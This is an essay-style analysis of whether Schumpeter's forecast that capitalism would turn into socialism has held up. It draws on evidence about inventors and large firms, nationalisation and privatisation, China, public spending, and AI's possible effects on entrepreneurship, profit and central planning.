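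The trend may also have reversed. Americans filed about 3.5 million applications to start a business in 2019, according to the Census Bureau, and have filed more than 5 million a year since 2021. Only about a third of these look likely to become firms with employees, and many of those will be restaurants and shops. The increase makes it harder to argue that Americans are losing interest in starting businesses, but it is weak evidence about innovation.

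### Inventors in large firms

Data on inventors themselves are more useful. *Where Have All the "Creative Talents" Gone?* (Akcigit and Goldschlag 2023) linked American patents to employment records and followed about 760,000 inventors from 2000 to 2016. It compared young firms (no more than five years old) with large incumbents (more than 20 years old, with at least 1,000 employees).

The share of inventors working for large incumbents rose from 49 to 57 per cent, while the share at young firms fell from 14 to 7.5 per cent. Inventors also became less likely to start firms. About 0.64 per cent did so in 2000, and the rate fell by roughly 44 per cent over the next 15 years. Firms started by inventors begin with 8.1 employees on average, compared with 5.7 for other new firms, and those that survive for five years grow by nearly 70 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for other survivors. Akcigit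 later presented this decline to a Federal Reserve audience alongside figures, headed "When Fewer Dare to Start", on economy-wide business entry.

Schumpeter's forecast of where inventors would work looks more accurate than that of Langlois, who expected the advantage to move towards smaller firms after 1990. But Schumpeter thought large firms would attract inventors because organised teams got better results, and Akcigit and Goldschlag found the opposite.

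They matched inventors who joined large incumbents with inventors of similar age, and with similar records over the previous four years, who joined young firms at the same time. Afterwards, those at the large firms earned 12.6 per cent more but applied for about 6 per cent fewer patents. Other inventors cited their work about 12 per cent less. Their patents also cited their own company's earlier patents more often, which usually means the invention is a small improvement on something the company already has.

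Akcigit and Goldschlag warn that these comparisons do not prove that large firms make inventors less productive. Ambitious people may prefer start-ups, for instance, and earlier patents do not reveal that ambition. A large firm may also ask an inventor to improve production or supervise colleagues, which is useful but does not lead to patents. The effect on the whole economy is also modest. By their rough calculation, the shift of inventors from young to large firms raised patent applications by 0.6 per cent and reduced citations by 5.3 per cent.

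Productivity growth slowed sharply after 2005, even though the number of inventors relative to the workforce rose by more than 70 per cent from 2000. *Trends in U.S. Business Dynamism and the Innovation Landscape* (2023) presents this as a puzzle and attributes part of it to how large firms use inventors. Another explanation is that ideas are getting harder to find. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb calculated in 2020 that keeping up the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chipmaking is one of the best examples of Schumpeter's routine innovation, because companies planned each improvement years ahead and usually delivered it, but it needed more and more people to maintain the same rate of progress.

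### Paying an inventor to do nothing

Akcigit and Goldschlag suggest one reason a company might pay an inventor more and get less from her. Their explanation builds on a theory by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared in the 2025 Nobel prize in economics.

In *A Model of Growth Through Creative Destruction* (1992), Aghion and Howitt turned Schumpeter's idea into mathematics. At any time, one firm makes the best version of a product and profits from it. Other firms do research because whoever invents a better version will earn the profit until somebody improves on it again. The leading firm has less reason to do research. If its product earns 10 million and a better version would earn 12 million, a newcomer would gain 12 million by introducing it, but the leader would gain only 2 million because it would give up the 10 million it already earns. In the basic model, newcomers therefore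 make all the innovations.

Now suppose that introducing the better version costs 5 million. A newcomer would make 12 − 5 = 7 million, so it would go ahead. The leader would spend 5 million to gain only 2 million, so it would not. But if the newcomer goes ahead, the leader loses its 10 million profit. The leader can therefore offer the inventor 8.5 million to work for it, which is more than the newcomer could pay her, and still keep 1.5 million. It then doesn't use her idea, so customers never get the better product.

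The example shows why large firms may hire many inventors without being good at innovation. It also affects whether the decline in new firms supports Schumpeter's thesis. He expected routine research to replace entrepreneurs, with innovation continuing without them. If established firms are instead paying entrepreneurs not to innovate, the economy is losing innovations that it still needs entrepreneurs to produce. Nobody knows how often companies do this, but the observed 6 per cent drop in patents is far too small for it to happen with most hires.

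### Who ends up owning the innovation?

A company can also buy a new firm outright. In *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma found that buyers of drug companies were less likely to continue developing a new drug if it would have competed with one they already sold. The researchers estimated that between 5.3 and 7.4 per cent of purchases served to end a competing project. Most of the other purchases, then, had some better reason. Large drug companies have the staff and money for clinical trials and worldwide sales, so a purchase can bring a drug to patients sooner.

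Large firms buy start-ups, so their share of innovation looks larger when measured by who owns the innovations rather than who developed them. Android was a small start-up when Google bought it in 2005, and its software became the most widely used on phones worldwide. Google's managers did most of the work of bringing it to market, but the founders had started the project and continued to lead it inside the company. A young company with venture capital is now more likely to sell itself to another company than to offer its shares to the public. Its founders have still done an entrepreneur's work, and the chance of a sale may have persuaded investors to back them. This resembles Baumol's division of labour, in which independents supply the radical ideas and large firms improve them.

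Aghion treats the power of established firms as the central danger to growth. *How to boost the payoff from innovation* (2022), a review of his book with Céline Antonin and Simon Bunel, *The Power of Creative Destruction*, explains that innovators need the prospect of a large temporary profit, so governments must protect it with patents. But successful innovators can use that profit to keep out later ones. Aghion and his co-authors think that computers made this worse by helping the most efficient firms expand into many markets at once. Growth rose during this expansion but later slowed, because a newcomer in almost any market had to compete with one of these firms and could expect little profit.

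Schumpeter had also expected established interests to resist innovation, but he thought large firms would make the entrepreneur unnecessary whatever governments did. Aghion and his co-authors believe competition policy can keep markets open to newcomers. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gave a similar warning when it announced the 2025 prize, saying that established companies would block innovation if nobody managed the conflicts that creative destruction causes.

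Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta together reported spending more than $110 billion on research and development in 2025. All American research and development, including by universities and government, came to about $940 billion in 2023. Yet neither company existed before 1998, and both began with students who built a product that established firms had not. Schumpeter would have recognised them as entrepreneurs of the old kind. If their companies now remain dominant for decades by buying every serious challenger, a few giant firms will own much of the world's innovation, as he expected. But their owners would also keep collecting enormous profits, which he had predicted would disappear.

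## Did capitalism give way to socialism?

Schumpeter lived to see one rich capitalist country, Britain, begin to socialise its industry. Labour won the 1945 election and by the summer of 1949 had nationalised the Bank of England, coal, the railways, electricity and gas. He discussed these events in the preface to his third edition, then turned to the United States in "The March into Socialism", his address of December 1949. These two short pieces contain his most specific forecasts, which are easier to check than those in the book.

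### Britain after Labour

Schumpeter expected private enterprise in Britain to win back some of the ground it had lost, "but not very much". The country was consuming more than it could afford, and American aid under the Marshall Plan covered the difference. To manage without that aid, a government would have to cut public spending and change who paid the taxes. He thought every such measure would look like a sacrifice demanded of workers, so governments of either party would do only the minimum. A Conservative victory would stop further nationalisation but change little else.

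This was a good forecast for the next thirty years. The Conservatives returned to power in 1951 and sold most of the steel industry and much of road haulage, but they kept the rest of the nationalised industries. ITCILO's *The Evolution and Performance of UK Privatization* notes that governments of both parties went on nationalising, in steel, cars, shipbuilding and aircraft. By 1979, according to *The Official History of Privatisation Vol II*, the nationalised industries employed about 1.75 million people and produced around 10.5 per cent of GDP.

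Margaret Thatcher's government then began to sell the state-owned industries. In March 1987 a Treasury minister told Parliament that the sales had already cut state industry's share of GDP by about a third (Hansard, 1987). By then the government had sold British Telecom, British Gas and British Airways, and steel, electricity, coal and the railways followed. By 1997 publicly owned industries employed less than 2 per cent of British workers, down from over 7 per cent in 1979.

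Schumpeter had allowed for a setback, but not "a serious or prolonged one". The actual setback undid almost everything Labour had nationalised, and it has lasted longer than the advance towards socialism before it. He expected failure to lead to more socialisation. That fits 1975, when the government took over the struggling carmaker British Leyland, but later governments sold the company off in pieces.

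### Inflation and price controls

In the December address, Schumpeter defined the march into socialism as the movement of people's economic affairs from the private to the public sphere. He thought wars had sped it up and that inflation would now do the same. When nearly everyone has a job, unions have little reason to hold back wage demands. Firms can meet these demands by borrowing from banks and raising prices, so inflation continues.

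He thought the usual remedies would fail. High interest rates would work only by causing unemployment, and governments would immediately step in to prevent that. Higher taxes on profits would leave firms with less money of their own, so they would borrow more. That left price controls, which he feared would end in "a surrender of private enterprise to public authority".

Suppose a firm sells a radio for 100 and spends 70 on wages and 25 on materials, for a profit of 5. If the union wins a 10 per cent rise, wages go up to 77, and the firm can keep its profit by charging 107. But if the government has fixed the price at 100, the firm loses 2 on every radio and has to ask officials for a higher price or a subsidy, so the officials decide which firms survive. Schumpeter expected people to blame private business for the resulting shortages and demand more regulation, and he thought they would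 never call the outcome socialism.

Schumpeter was right that inflation would persist. McCraw reports that Schumpeter's former student Arthur Smithies called him remarkably prescient in 1981 about inflation, which had seemed an obsession of his in the 1940s. Schumpeter was also right that governments would try controls. Richard Nixon, a Republican president, froze American wages and prices in 1971, and some form of control lasted until 1974.

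But the United States then dropped the controls and used the remedy he had ruled out. From 1979 the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, pushed interest rates to nearly 20 per cent. Unemployment reached 10.8 per cent in late 1982, while inflation fell from 13.5 per cent in 1980 to 3.2 per cent in 1983. The government let this happen, and voters re-elected Ronald Reagan by a landslide in 1984. When inflation returned in 2021, the Federal Reserve raised interest rates again and the government imposed no general price controls.

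Schumpeter also underestimated the opponents of economic planning. He joked in the address that economists held congresses on a mountain in Switzerland to condemn almost everything modern governments did, and that nobody had even bothered to attack them. He meant the Mont Pelerin Society, which Hayek had founded in 1947. Hayek later influenced Thatcher, and another founding member, Milton Friedman, did much to persuade economists that central banks could stop inflation.

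### France and Sweden

France was one of two other rich countries that came closer than the United States to what Schumpeter had described. In 1982 a Socialist government there nationalised five large industrial groups and most of the remaining private banks, and it paid the shareholders in bonds, much as he had recommended. The change was orderly, as he had said it could be, but a conservative government began selling the companies in 1986.

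Henrekson and Jakobsson (2001), in *Where Schumpeter Was Nearly Right*, found that the Swedish economy closely followed Schumpeter's predictions until about 1980. Large firms increasingly dominated production and innovation, individual entrepreneurs mattered less, and the public became more hostile to capitalism. The trade unions proposed *wage-earner funds*, which would gradually take over ownership of industry. Under their 1976 plan, larger companies would issue new shares worth 20 per cent of their profits to these funds every year.

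Suppose a company is worth 100 million and earns 10 million a year. It would issue new shares worth 2 million, increasing the number of shares by 2 per cent. After one year the original owners would hold 1/1.02 of the company, or about 98 per cent. After 35 years they would hold 1/1.02³⁵, or 50 per cent, and they would soon lose control, although none of their shares had been taken.

Swedish business owners resisted the plan for wage-earner funds much harder than Schumpeter would have expected. In October 1983 they led a march of about 75,000 people through Stockholm. Parliament passed a much weaker version of the plan, and a centre-right government abolished the funds in the early 1990s. Even the original plan would not quite have met Schumpeter's definition of socialism, because it would have given control to the unions rather than to a central authority.

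Henrekson and Jakobsson argue that Sweden turned back because the failure of socialism in Eastern Europe became obvious and because entrepreneurship revived in the West, which Schumpeter had not foreseen. They also show that Swedish tax and industrial policies had favoured large firms and discouraged private fortunes. This makes even Sweden's experience before 1980 weaker evidence for Schumpeter's theory. He thought capitalism produced these changes by its own development, but in Sweden politicians had helped them along and could stop doing so.

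State ownership declined in most of the world during the same period. William Megginson and Jeffry Netter estimated in *From State to Market* (2001) that state-owned firms' share of world output fell from more than 10 per cent in 1979 to less than 6 per cent about twenty years later.

### The Soviet Union and its neighbours

Ferguson (2020), in *Capitalism, Socialism and Nationalism*, argues that capitalism survived "precisely because socialism did not work". He cites estimates that the Soviet economy was never more than 44 per cent the size of the American one after 1945, and was less than a third of its size by 1991, when the Soviet Union broke up. Russia then sold or gave away most of its industry. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development put the private sector's share of Russian output at 5 per cent in 1991 and 70 per cent in 1997.

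The Soviet collapse does not refute Schumpeter's account of how socialism would arise, because he never thought capitalism had produced socialism in Russia. He expected the Soviet Union to nationalise industry in the countries it conquered because state-owned industry is easier for a conqueror to exploit and cannot become a centre of opposition. He even thought the growth of Russian power might hold back socialism as most people understood it.

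The collapse counts against Schumpeter's claim that socialism could work. He had blamed the faults of the Soviet system largely on the country's backwardness, but by the 1980s the Soviet Union had been industrialising for half a century and had giant enterprises and trained managers. Czechoslovakia is a better test because it was already an industrial country when the Communists took power in 1948. By Angus Maddison's estimates, its income per head was about nine-tenths of Austria's in 1937 and only a little over half in 1989. Soviet domination and Austria's Marshall aid may explain part of the gap. Austria also had a large state sector, so the comparison is better evidence about central planning than about public ownership.

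No Communist country fully adopted Schumpeter's blueprint, in which a central board sets prices for materials and lets managers decide how much to buy. In his introduction to Schumpeter's book, Swedberg calls the blueprint "utopian and naïve", though he accepts that nobody can know whether it would have worked better than Soviet planning. Hungary came closest. In 1968 it abolished compulsory production targets and told state firms to pay attention to profits. The Hungarian economist János Kornai found that officials kept rescuing firms that lost money, so managers had little reason to cut costs. Schumpeter's rule that managers must produce as cheaply as possible depends on the government being willing to let firms fail.

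Ferguson's explanation fits Eastern Europe better than it fits Britain. Western governments began privatising while many experts still overrated the Soviet economy. Ferguson himself notes that Paul Samuelson's bestselling economics textbook still projected in 1980 that Soviet output would overtake American output, and that its 1989 edition said a command economy could "even thrive". Britain started selling its nationalised industries mainly because of its own experience with them. The Soviet collapse made it harder to argue for renationalising them.

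### China

China is now the most important case for anyone who thinks Schumpeter may still be right about central control. In 1978 state firms produced nearly four-fifths of China's industrial output, and collectives produced almost all the rest. The World Bank economist Chunlin Zhang estimated that by 2017 state firms accounted for only 23 to 28 per cent of GDP.

The Communist Party can still overrule private owners. In 2017, according to official figures, 73 per cent of private companies had party organisations inside them. In 2020 regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's public share sale two days before trading was due to start, and in 2021 the government banned for-profit tutoring of children in school subjects. That year a state-backed investor bought 1 per cent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and received a seat on the subsidiary's board.

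Whether this is socialism in Schumpeter's sense depends on how often the party uses its power. In his model, socialist managers had a great deal of freedom, so a planned economy could look fairly decentralised from day to day, but a central board decided how much to invest and what to charge for materials. In China, the owner of a private toy factory decides which toys to make and whether to expand, buys plastic at market prices, and loses his own money if the toys do not sell. The state controls banking, energy and other important industries much more directly, and it can veto decisions in the rest of the economy.

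The order of events in China was also the reverse of what Schumpeter predicted. China adopted central planning when it was poor and agrarian, and grew rich while abandoning much of that planning. Since about 2012 the party has tightened its control again, and large Chinese state firms have grown with the economy. The International Monetary Fund calculated in 2020 that state-owned companies' share of the assets of the world's 2,000 largest firms had doubled in a decade, to 20 per cent. State ownership has therefore recovered somewhat worldwide, though mostly outside the rich capitalist countries Schumpeter was writing about.

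### What governments spend

Government spending is the best evidence in Schumpeter's favour. The table uses official American figures and shows percentages of GDP:

| Year | All federal spending | Federal payments to individuals |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 10 | 2 |
| 1980 | 21 | 10 |
| 2000 | 18 | 10 |
| 2025 | 23 | about 15 |

Payments to individuals, mostly pensions and health care, account for nearly all of the increase since 1940. State and local spending brings the public total to well over a third of GDP.

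Other rich countries spend more. Vito Tanzi and Ludger Schuknecht calculated in *Public Spending in the 20th Century* (2000) that average government spending in a group of industrial countries rose from about 23 per cent of GDP in 1937 to about 43 per cent in 1980. The average across the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, was also about 43 per cent in 2023. Roughly half of this was social spending, such as pensions, health care and unemployment benefits. Government spending as a share of GDP grew quickly for the first forty years after Schumpeter's book and has stayed about the same since.

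A government can spend a great deal without controlling production. Britain's public spending was a little over 40 per cent of GDP when Thatcher took office and is about 44 per cent now, even though the state has sold nearly all the industries it owned then.

Governments do run some production themselves. The British government owns most hospitals and employs their staff, almost every government runs schools, and governments employ about 18 per cent of workers across the OECD. So part of the economy is socialised in every rich country, even by a strict definition. But most governments already ran schools, armies and post offices long before Schumpeter wrote, and he expected them to take over manufacturing and finance as well.

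### Governments as shareholders

The United States government has recently begun to buy stakes in private companies in peacetime and without a financial crisis. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which mines rare earths, and guaranteed the company a minimum price for ten years. In August the government took about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, paid from grants it had already awarded. In January 2026 it announced a plan to take about 10 per cent of another mining company, USA Rare Earth.

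The Intel purchase is not socialism in Schumpeter's sense. The government took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters, so the same people still decided what Intel would make. The purchase also came to less than 0.02 per cent of the value of all shares listed in the United States. Even Norway's oil fund, which owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares, does not try to run the companies.

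A government can gain some control over a company while owning little or none of it. When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, the American government received a single "golden share", which pays no dividends but lets the president veto certain decisions, such as closing plants or moving jobs abroad. That September, U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois after the administration objected. In Britain, Parliament gave ministers the power in April 2025 to keep British Steel's blast furnaces running against the wishes of its Chinese owner, which kept its shares.

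These two cases fit Schumpeter's definition, at least for the plants concerned, because he defined socialism by control rather than ownership. A country in which ministers made such decisions every week for thousands of firms would be socialist in his sense even if every share stayed in private hands, but no rich country is close to that.

The reasons for the new policies also differ from Schumpeter's. The American government has justified them mainly by national security and competition with China, and a government that buys into a mine because it fears a foreign supplier is not responding to the decline of the entrepreneur. When Schumpeter listed British industries to nationalise in 1938, he set armaments and shipbuilding apart as cases that would need "special, mostly non-economic reasons".

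### Was he wrong?

The answer depends on whether socialism means central control of production or just a large public sector:

| Country | Central control of production? | Large public sector? |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union before 1991 | Yes | Yes |
| China today | In part | Yes |
| Britain in 1979 | In some industries | Yes |
| Britain today | No | Yes |
| United States today | No | Yes, mainly through benefits |

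Schumpeter's forecast has failed so far by his own definition, since no rich capitalist country has put production under a central authority and kept it there. Pierre Lemieux also rejects the theory in his 2022 review for the Cato Institute, arguing that neither system works as Schumpeter believed and that capitalism therefore does not turn into socialism. He notes that only a tenth of the largest American corporations of 1955 were still on Fortune's list in 2021. However, he accepts that the cultural changes Schumpeter described might threaten free markets.

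McCloskey also considers the predictions "largely falsified by events", and blames Schumpeter for ignoring the power of ideas and persuasion. The history of inflation policy supports her view, since economists' arguments helped to change what governments thought possible. In an essay on Schumpeter and Galbraith, McCloskey writes that most intellectuals of the 1930s and early 1940s shared Schumpeter's pessimism. If so, he may have mistaken the mood of a bad decade for a permanent trend, although he had first made the prediction in 1918.

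Other readers think Schumpeter foresaw the mixed economy, in which private firms operate alongside high taxes, regulation and public services. His 1949 address lists policies that even opponents of socialism had come to accept, including measures to prevent depressions, redistributive taxes and social security. Nearly all of them are still in place. Milton and Rose Friedman similarly observed in *Free to Choose* (1980) that the United States had enacted almost every economic proposal in the Socialist Party's 1928 platform. They were right about unemployment insurance and pensions. Their only examples of public ownership of the railways were Amtrak, which runs passenger trains, and the freight company Conrail, which the government sold in 1987.

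Schumpeter described the mixed economy well, but it does not fulfil his prediction. He refused to call its policies socialist, and he doubted that capitalism burdened with them would keep growing. He thought that if it stagnated, even the enemies of socialism might accept full planning as the lesser evil. Western economies slowed down in the 1970s, but their voters mostly chose governments that promised less planning.

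Kingston (2024) concludes in *Schumpeter's vision* that Schumpeter was right about the decay of capitalism but wrong about what would replace it. One way to defend the first conclusion is to use Schumpeter's broad idea of capitalism as a civilisation of family fortunes. He thought this civilisation was rapidly disappearing, and in the 1949 preface he wrote that nobody in England was still rich after taxes.

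Large fortunes shrank for another thirty years, then recovered. Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman estimated in 2016 that the richest 0.1 per cent of American families owned 7 per cent of household wealth in 1978 and 22 per cent in 2012. Other economists find a smaller increase, but hardly anyone now thinks great fortunes are disappearing. So the forecast fails even this test, the one most favourable to Schumpeter.

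### Has his time run out?

Schumpeter's defenders can still say it is too early to judge, since he called a century a "short run". The Fraser Institute's *Entrepreneurial Economist Predicted Socialism* (2023) treats the growth of government as a sign that the transition may be beginning.

How much this reply helps depends on how long he is allowed. Suppose that someone in 1942 thought there was a 50 per cent chance that Schumpeter was right and a 50 per cent chance that socialism would never come. Suppose also that, if he was right, socialism was equally likely to arrive in any year of the period allowed. By 2026, 84 years have passed without it:

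| Years allowed from 1942 | Chance of waiting 84 years if he was right | Chance that he was right, after the wait |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16% | 14% |
| 200 | 58% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 92% | 48% |
| No limit | 100% | 50% |

In the second row, for example, the last figure is 0.58 ÷ (0.58 + 1) = 0.37. The wait so far is strong evidence against Schumpeter's forecast if the limit is 100 years. If there is no limit, no wait, however long, is evidence against the forecast, and it is safe only because nothing could ever count against it.

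A defender can ask for more time and still make a testable claim by showing that the tendencies Schumpeter described have continued. Some have, such as the spread of ownership through funds whose savers never see the companies they own. But after 1979 control of industry moved from public to private hands, the opposite of what he predicted. A defender who calls this a temporary setback would have to say in advance when it should end and how anyone could tell. One measure is the share of a country's investment that public authorities decide. In Britain the nationalised industries alone accounted for 14 per cent of all investment in 1979. If public authorities in the rich countries decide no larger a share in 2042, a century after Schumpeter published his forecast, than they did in 1979, the forecast will have failed.

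## Does artificial intelligence make the prediction more likely?

Artificial intelligence (AI) gives Schumpeter's defenders a new reason to argue that his prediction may still come true. Machines now do some of the work he expected trained specialists to do, and several economists have asked whether this could end profit or make central planning practical. Others see AI as a source of renewal. *AI and the Economy* (2026) describes it as the latest of many waves of creative destruction through which capitalism reinvents itself. But Schumpeter expected new products to keep arriving while capitalism declined, so another wave of them does not contradict him. Whether AI supports his prediction depends more on who introduces the products and who keeps the profit.

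### Research as a set of tasks

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2019 chapter by Aghion, Jones and Jones, treats production as a set of tasks. Machines do the tasks that engineers have learned to automate, and people do the rest. Automation is at least 200 years old, and AI extends it to skilled work, including some laboratory research. The chapter then treats the production of new ideas the same way.

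If tasks mostly cannot replace one another, the slowest task limits the whole project. A drug company that can design a thousand compounds in an afternoon still has to wait for clinical trials. If a project takes 100 days and machines do 90 days of the work instantly, it still takes 10 days.

The tasks left to people also take a growing share of spending. Baumol noticed this pattern in 1967. Farming became so productive that people now spend a small part of their income on food, while services whose productivity grows slowly take more of it. Aghion and colleagues simulated an economy in which machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Eventually people did almost none of the tasks but still earned about two-thirds of national income, because the few they did were essential and expensive.

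By the same reasoning, entrepreneurs could become more important as research becomes routine. Suppose that a new product costs 90 in research and 10 in the entrepreneur's work of choosing the idea and winning over lenders and customers. If AI makes only the research cheaper, the entrepreneur's share of the cost rises:

| Cost of research | Cost of the entrepreneur's work | Entrepreneur's share of the total |
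|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 10% |
| 45 | 10 | 18% |
| 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 1 | 10 | 91% |

Schumpeter expected the entrepreneur's importance to shrink steadily. In this example, it grows until machines can also do the entrepreneur's work, and then collapses. Rapid progress in automated research is therefore weak evidence that the entrepreneur will become obsolete, unless that progress extends to the entrepreneur's own tasks.

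### The research team or the entrepreneur?

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has estimated how much of its researchers' work can be handed to AI *agents*, programs that carry out a task over many steps. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that agents finished 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help in October, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports a rise from 13 to 35 per cent. Success also varied by type of work. It was 79 per cent when agents monitored the training of new models for problems, but 25 per cent when they wrote the code that runs finished models for users.

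Researchers may have changed which tasks they handed over to AI, so the figures may partly reflect better delegation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, looked at results instead. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that METR found OpenAI's rival Anthropic was improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times its historical rate, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase, though it could not run a controlled experiment.

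AI agents are replacing parts of the research teams that Schumpeter expected to replace the entrepreneur. Asked hypothetically in an OpenAI survey, the median researcher would have given up 40 per cent of the team's staff to keep the agents. People at OpenAI still decided what to build, paid for it and found customers.

People's lead over AI in producing ideas looks less secure. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' judgement and discussed ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra, which they credited to people. But they said that the company's agent Codex had helped to produce key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage, although *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that "humans are still central to AI development".

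The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize with Aghion and Howitt, gives a reason to expect more from AI. He told Chicago Booth Review's podcast that much innovation recombines existing ideas, which is easier when people can find out what is already known. AI systems are trained on far more text than any engineer has read, so they may be good at finding technologies that might work together.

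Langlois's objection still applies, because an AI system cannot learn from reading whether customers will want something they have never tried. But Langlois also observes that scientific knowledge comes from trial and error, and machines can try things. If an AI system designed a product, persuaded a bank to lend and kept changing the product until people bought it, it would be performing the entrepreneur's function, which Schumpeter did not reserve for individuals. The system's owner would collect the profit without doing any of the work, but the function would not be obsolete or even routine, since many of the attempts would fail.

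### Could full automation end profit?

The economist Branko Milanović, in *Artificial intelligence and future of capitalism*, asks what AI would do to profit if Marx was right that only labour creates surplus value. Jacobin republished the essay in July 2026 as *What Marx Can Tell Us About Artificial Intelligence*. If firms in an automated industry spend 990 on machines and materials and 10 on wages, and their workers produce a surplus of 10, the firms earn 1 per cent on their investment of 1,000. With no workers, they would earn nothing. Milanović concludes that a fully automated economy could not remain capitalist, because nobody invests for a return of zero. He cites both Marx and Schumpeter for the point that capitalism needs profit.

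But he expects a different outcome if a second, labour-intensive industry develops alongside the first. Suppose that it spends 100 on machines and materials and 400 on wages, and produces a surplus of 400. Investors move their money to wherever it earns most, until both industries earn the same rate of profit. The two industries together produce a surplus of 410 on an investment of 1,500, or about 27 per cent. The automated industry then receives 273 on its investment of 1,000, although its own workers produced a surplus of only 10.

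Milanović thinks such an industry will develop, because people will pay for human nurses, cooks and ice skaters even when machines can do similar things. One reader of his essay doubted that this preference would last among people who grow up surrounded by AI-made work. If it faded, that would leave Milanović's other remedy, massive redistribution to people without jobs.

He reaches the same conclusion without Marx by asking who would buy the products if nobody earned wages. Another reader answered with an argument from the Polish economist Michał Kalecki. When workers spend everything they earn, firms get back in sales what they paid in wages, so total profit equals what the owners spend on investment and on themselves. If owners spend 500 on new equipment and 300 on their own consumption, profits are 800 whether wages are 1,000 or nothing. An economy in which the rich sold only to one another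 could therefore be profitable, though grotesque. This answers the argument about demand but not the one based on Marx's theory of value, which most economists reject.

Albrecht's *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* discusses the extreme assumptions needed for labour's share of income to fall to zero. Either machines must be perfect substitutes for people in every task, or capital must keep growing faster than labour without limit. In both cases the owners of capital would receive nearly all of national income, the reverse of what Schumpeter predicted for the bourgeoisie.

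Schumpeter's own argument for vanishing profit requires only that many firms can develop the same new process at the same cost, not full automation. AI could bring this closer by letting all of them rent equally good research agents. But the profit could then go to whoever owns the computers that run the agents. Suppose a new process would save 6 million and there is only enough computing power to develop it once. Firms that know this will bid for the computing power until it costs almost 6 million. The winning firm then earns almost nothing from its innovation, as Schumpeter expected, and the owner of the computers receives nearly all of the savings.

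Something like this happened early in the AI boom. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI models, made a profit of about $73 billion on sales of $130 billion in its financial year to January 2025. OpenAI, which needed those chips and had several strong competitors, expected to lose about $5 billion in 2024, according to CNBC. Rivals may eventually make enough chips to reduce Nvidia's profit, which would fit Schumpeter's view that monopoly gains are temporary. But a company with a much better model than anyone else could stop renting it out and use it to develop its own products.

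Aghion and colleagues describe a different danger in an appendix. An inventor might spend two years on a product if she expects five years of profit before somebody improves on it, but she may not start if AI would let a rival do so after five months. When some steps in research still need people, this could slow growth or even end it. Schumpeter thought profit would disappear because entrepreneurs were no longer necessary. In this case, profit would disappear while entrepreneurs were still needed, so a government might have to pay for innovation itself. Public control could then grow because routine research had not replaced people.

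### Expensive models and tiny firms

Schumpeter expected giant firms to drive out small ones, and the cost of building the most advanced AI models favours giants. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimates that the cost of training the most expensive models has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and will pass $1 billion by 2027. Using AI heavily is expensive too, and few new companies could pay for each employee to use it as much as OpenAI's researchers do. EconoTimes reports that the median researcher there used $2,400 of agents a day at list prices in October 2026, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. At the 90th percentile, the figure was $23,000 a day, or nearly $6 million a year.

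However, most new companies do not need to train a model or do research at that pace. The economist Avi Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, expects AI to let one person do what used to take whole departments. He cites an experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble real product-development problems. Individuals with AI wrote proposals as good as those from two-person teams without it, but nobody had to bring a product to market.

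Figures on new companies support the same conclusion. Carta, which keeps ownership records for American start-ups, found that the share with a single founder rose from 24 per cent in 2019 to 36 per cent in the first half of 2025, though its data do not show how much of the increase AI caused. With only a handful of staff and no outside investors, Maor Shlomo built Base44, a tool that lets people create software by describing it. The website company Wix bought Base44 for $80 million about six months after he started.

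Shlomo was an entrepreneur in Schumpeter's sense, and AI made his work possible by doing jobs he could not have afforded to hire people for. The sale also transferred his product to a larger company. Many small firms also depend on a few AI developers, which can raise their prices or copy a successful customer's product. Goldfarb thinks competition between developers, and models that anyone can download, will limit this power.

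Newcomers have played a large part in building the AI industry. Google's researchers published the design behind today's language models in 2017, but OpenAI, then a small laboratory, turned it into ChatGPT five years later. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and The Rundown AI described its sale of shares to the public in November 2026 as the biggest ever. AI may eventually make such founders unnecessary, but so far people who left or challenged established organisations have still built giant companies within a few years in the industry that does most to automate research.

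### Could a central planner use AI?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens Hayek's case for leaving decisions to people on the spot. AI can record local knowledge that used to exist only in people's heads, and it can process far more information than any human manager. They therefore expect larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers.

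Hitzig and Brynjolfsson presented a model of a local entrepreneur and a headquarters at a workshop in September 2025. For example, a woman might run a café for a chain and know what her customers like. She could make an improvement that adds 10 to what the café earns with the chain's help. If she owned the café, the improvement would also add 6 to what she could earn without the chain. The two sides bargain over the earnings, and each receives half of any increase in the joint total plus half of any increase in what it could earn alone. As the owner, she would get 5 + 3 = 8. If headquarters owned the café, she could not run it alone and would get only 5. If the improvement costs her 7, she would make it only if she owned the café.

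While a café manager's knowledge stays in her head, headquarters cannot run the café well without her, so owning the building gives it no stronger reason to make improvements. She should therefore own the building. Once AI can learn what she knows from sales records and conversations, headquarters can own both the café and the knowledge. Owning both gives it a stronger reason to make improvements, and central ownership is better if headquarters' improvements matter more than hers. Headquarters can still keep track of only a limited number of cafés, but AI raises that number too.

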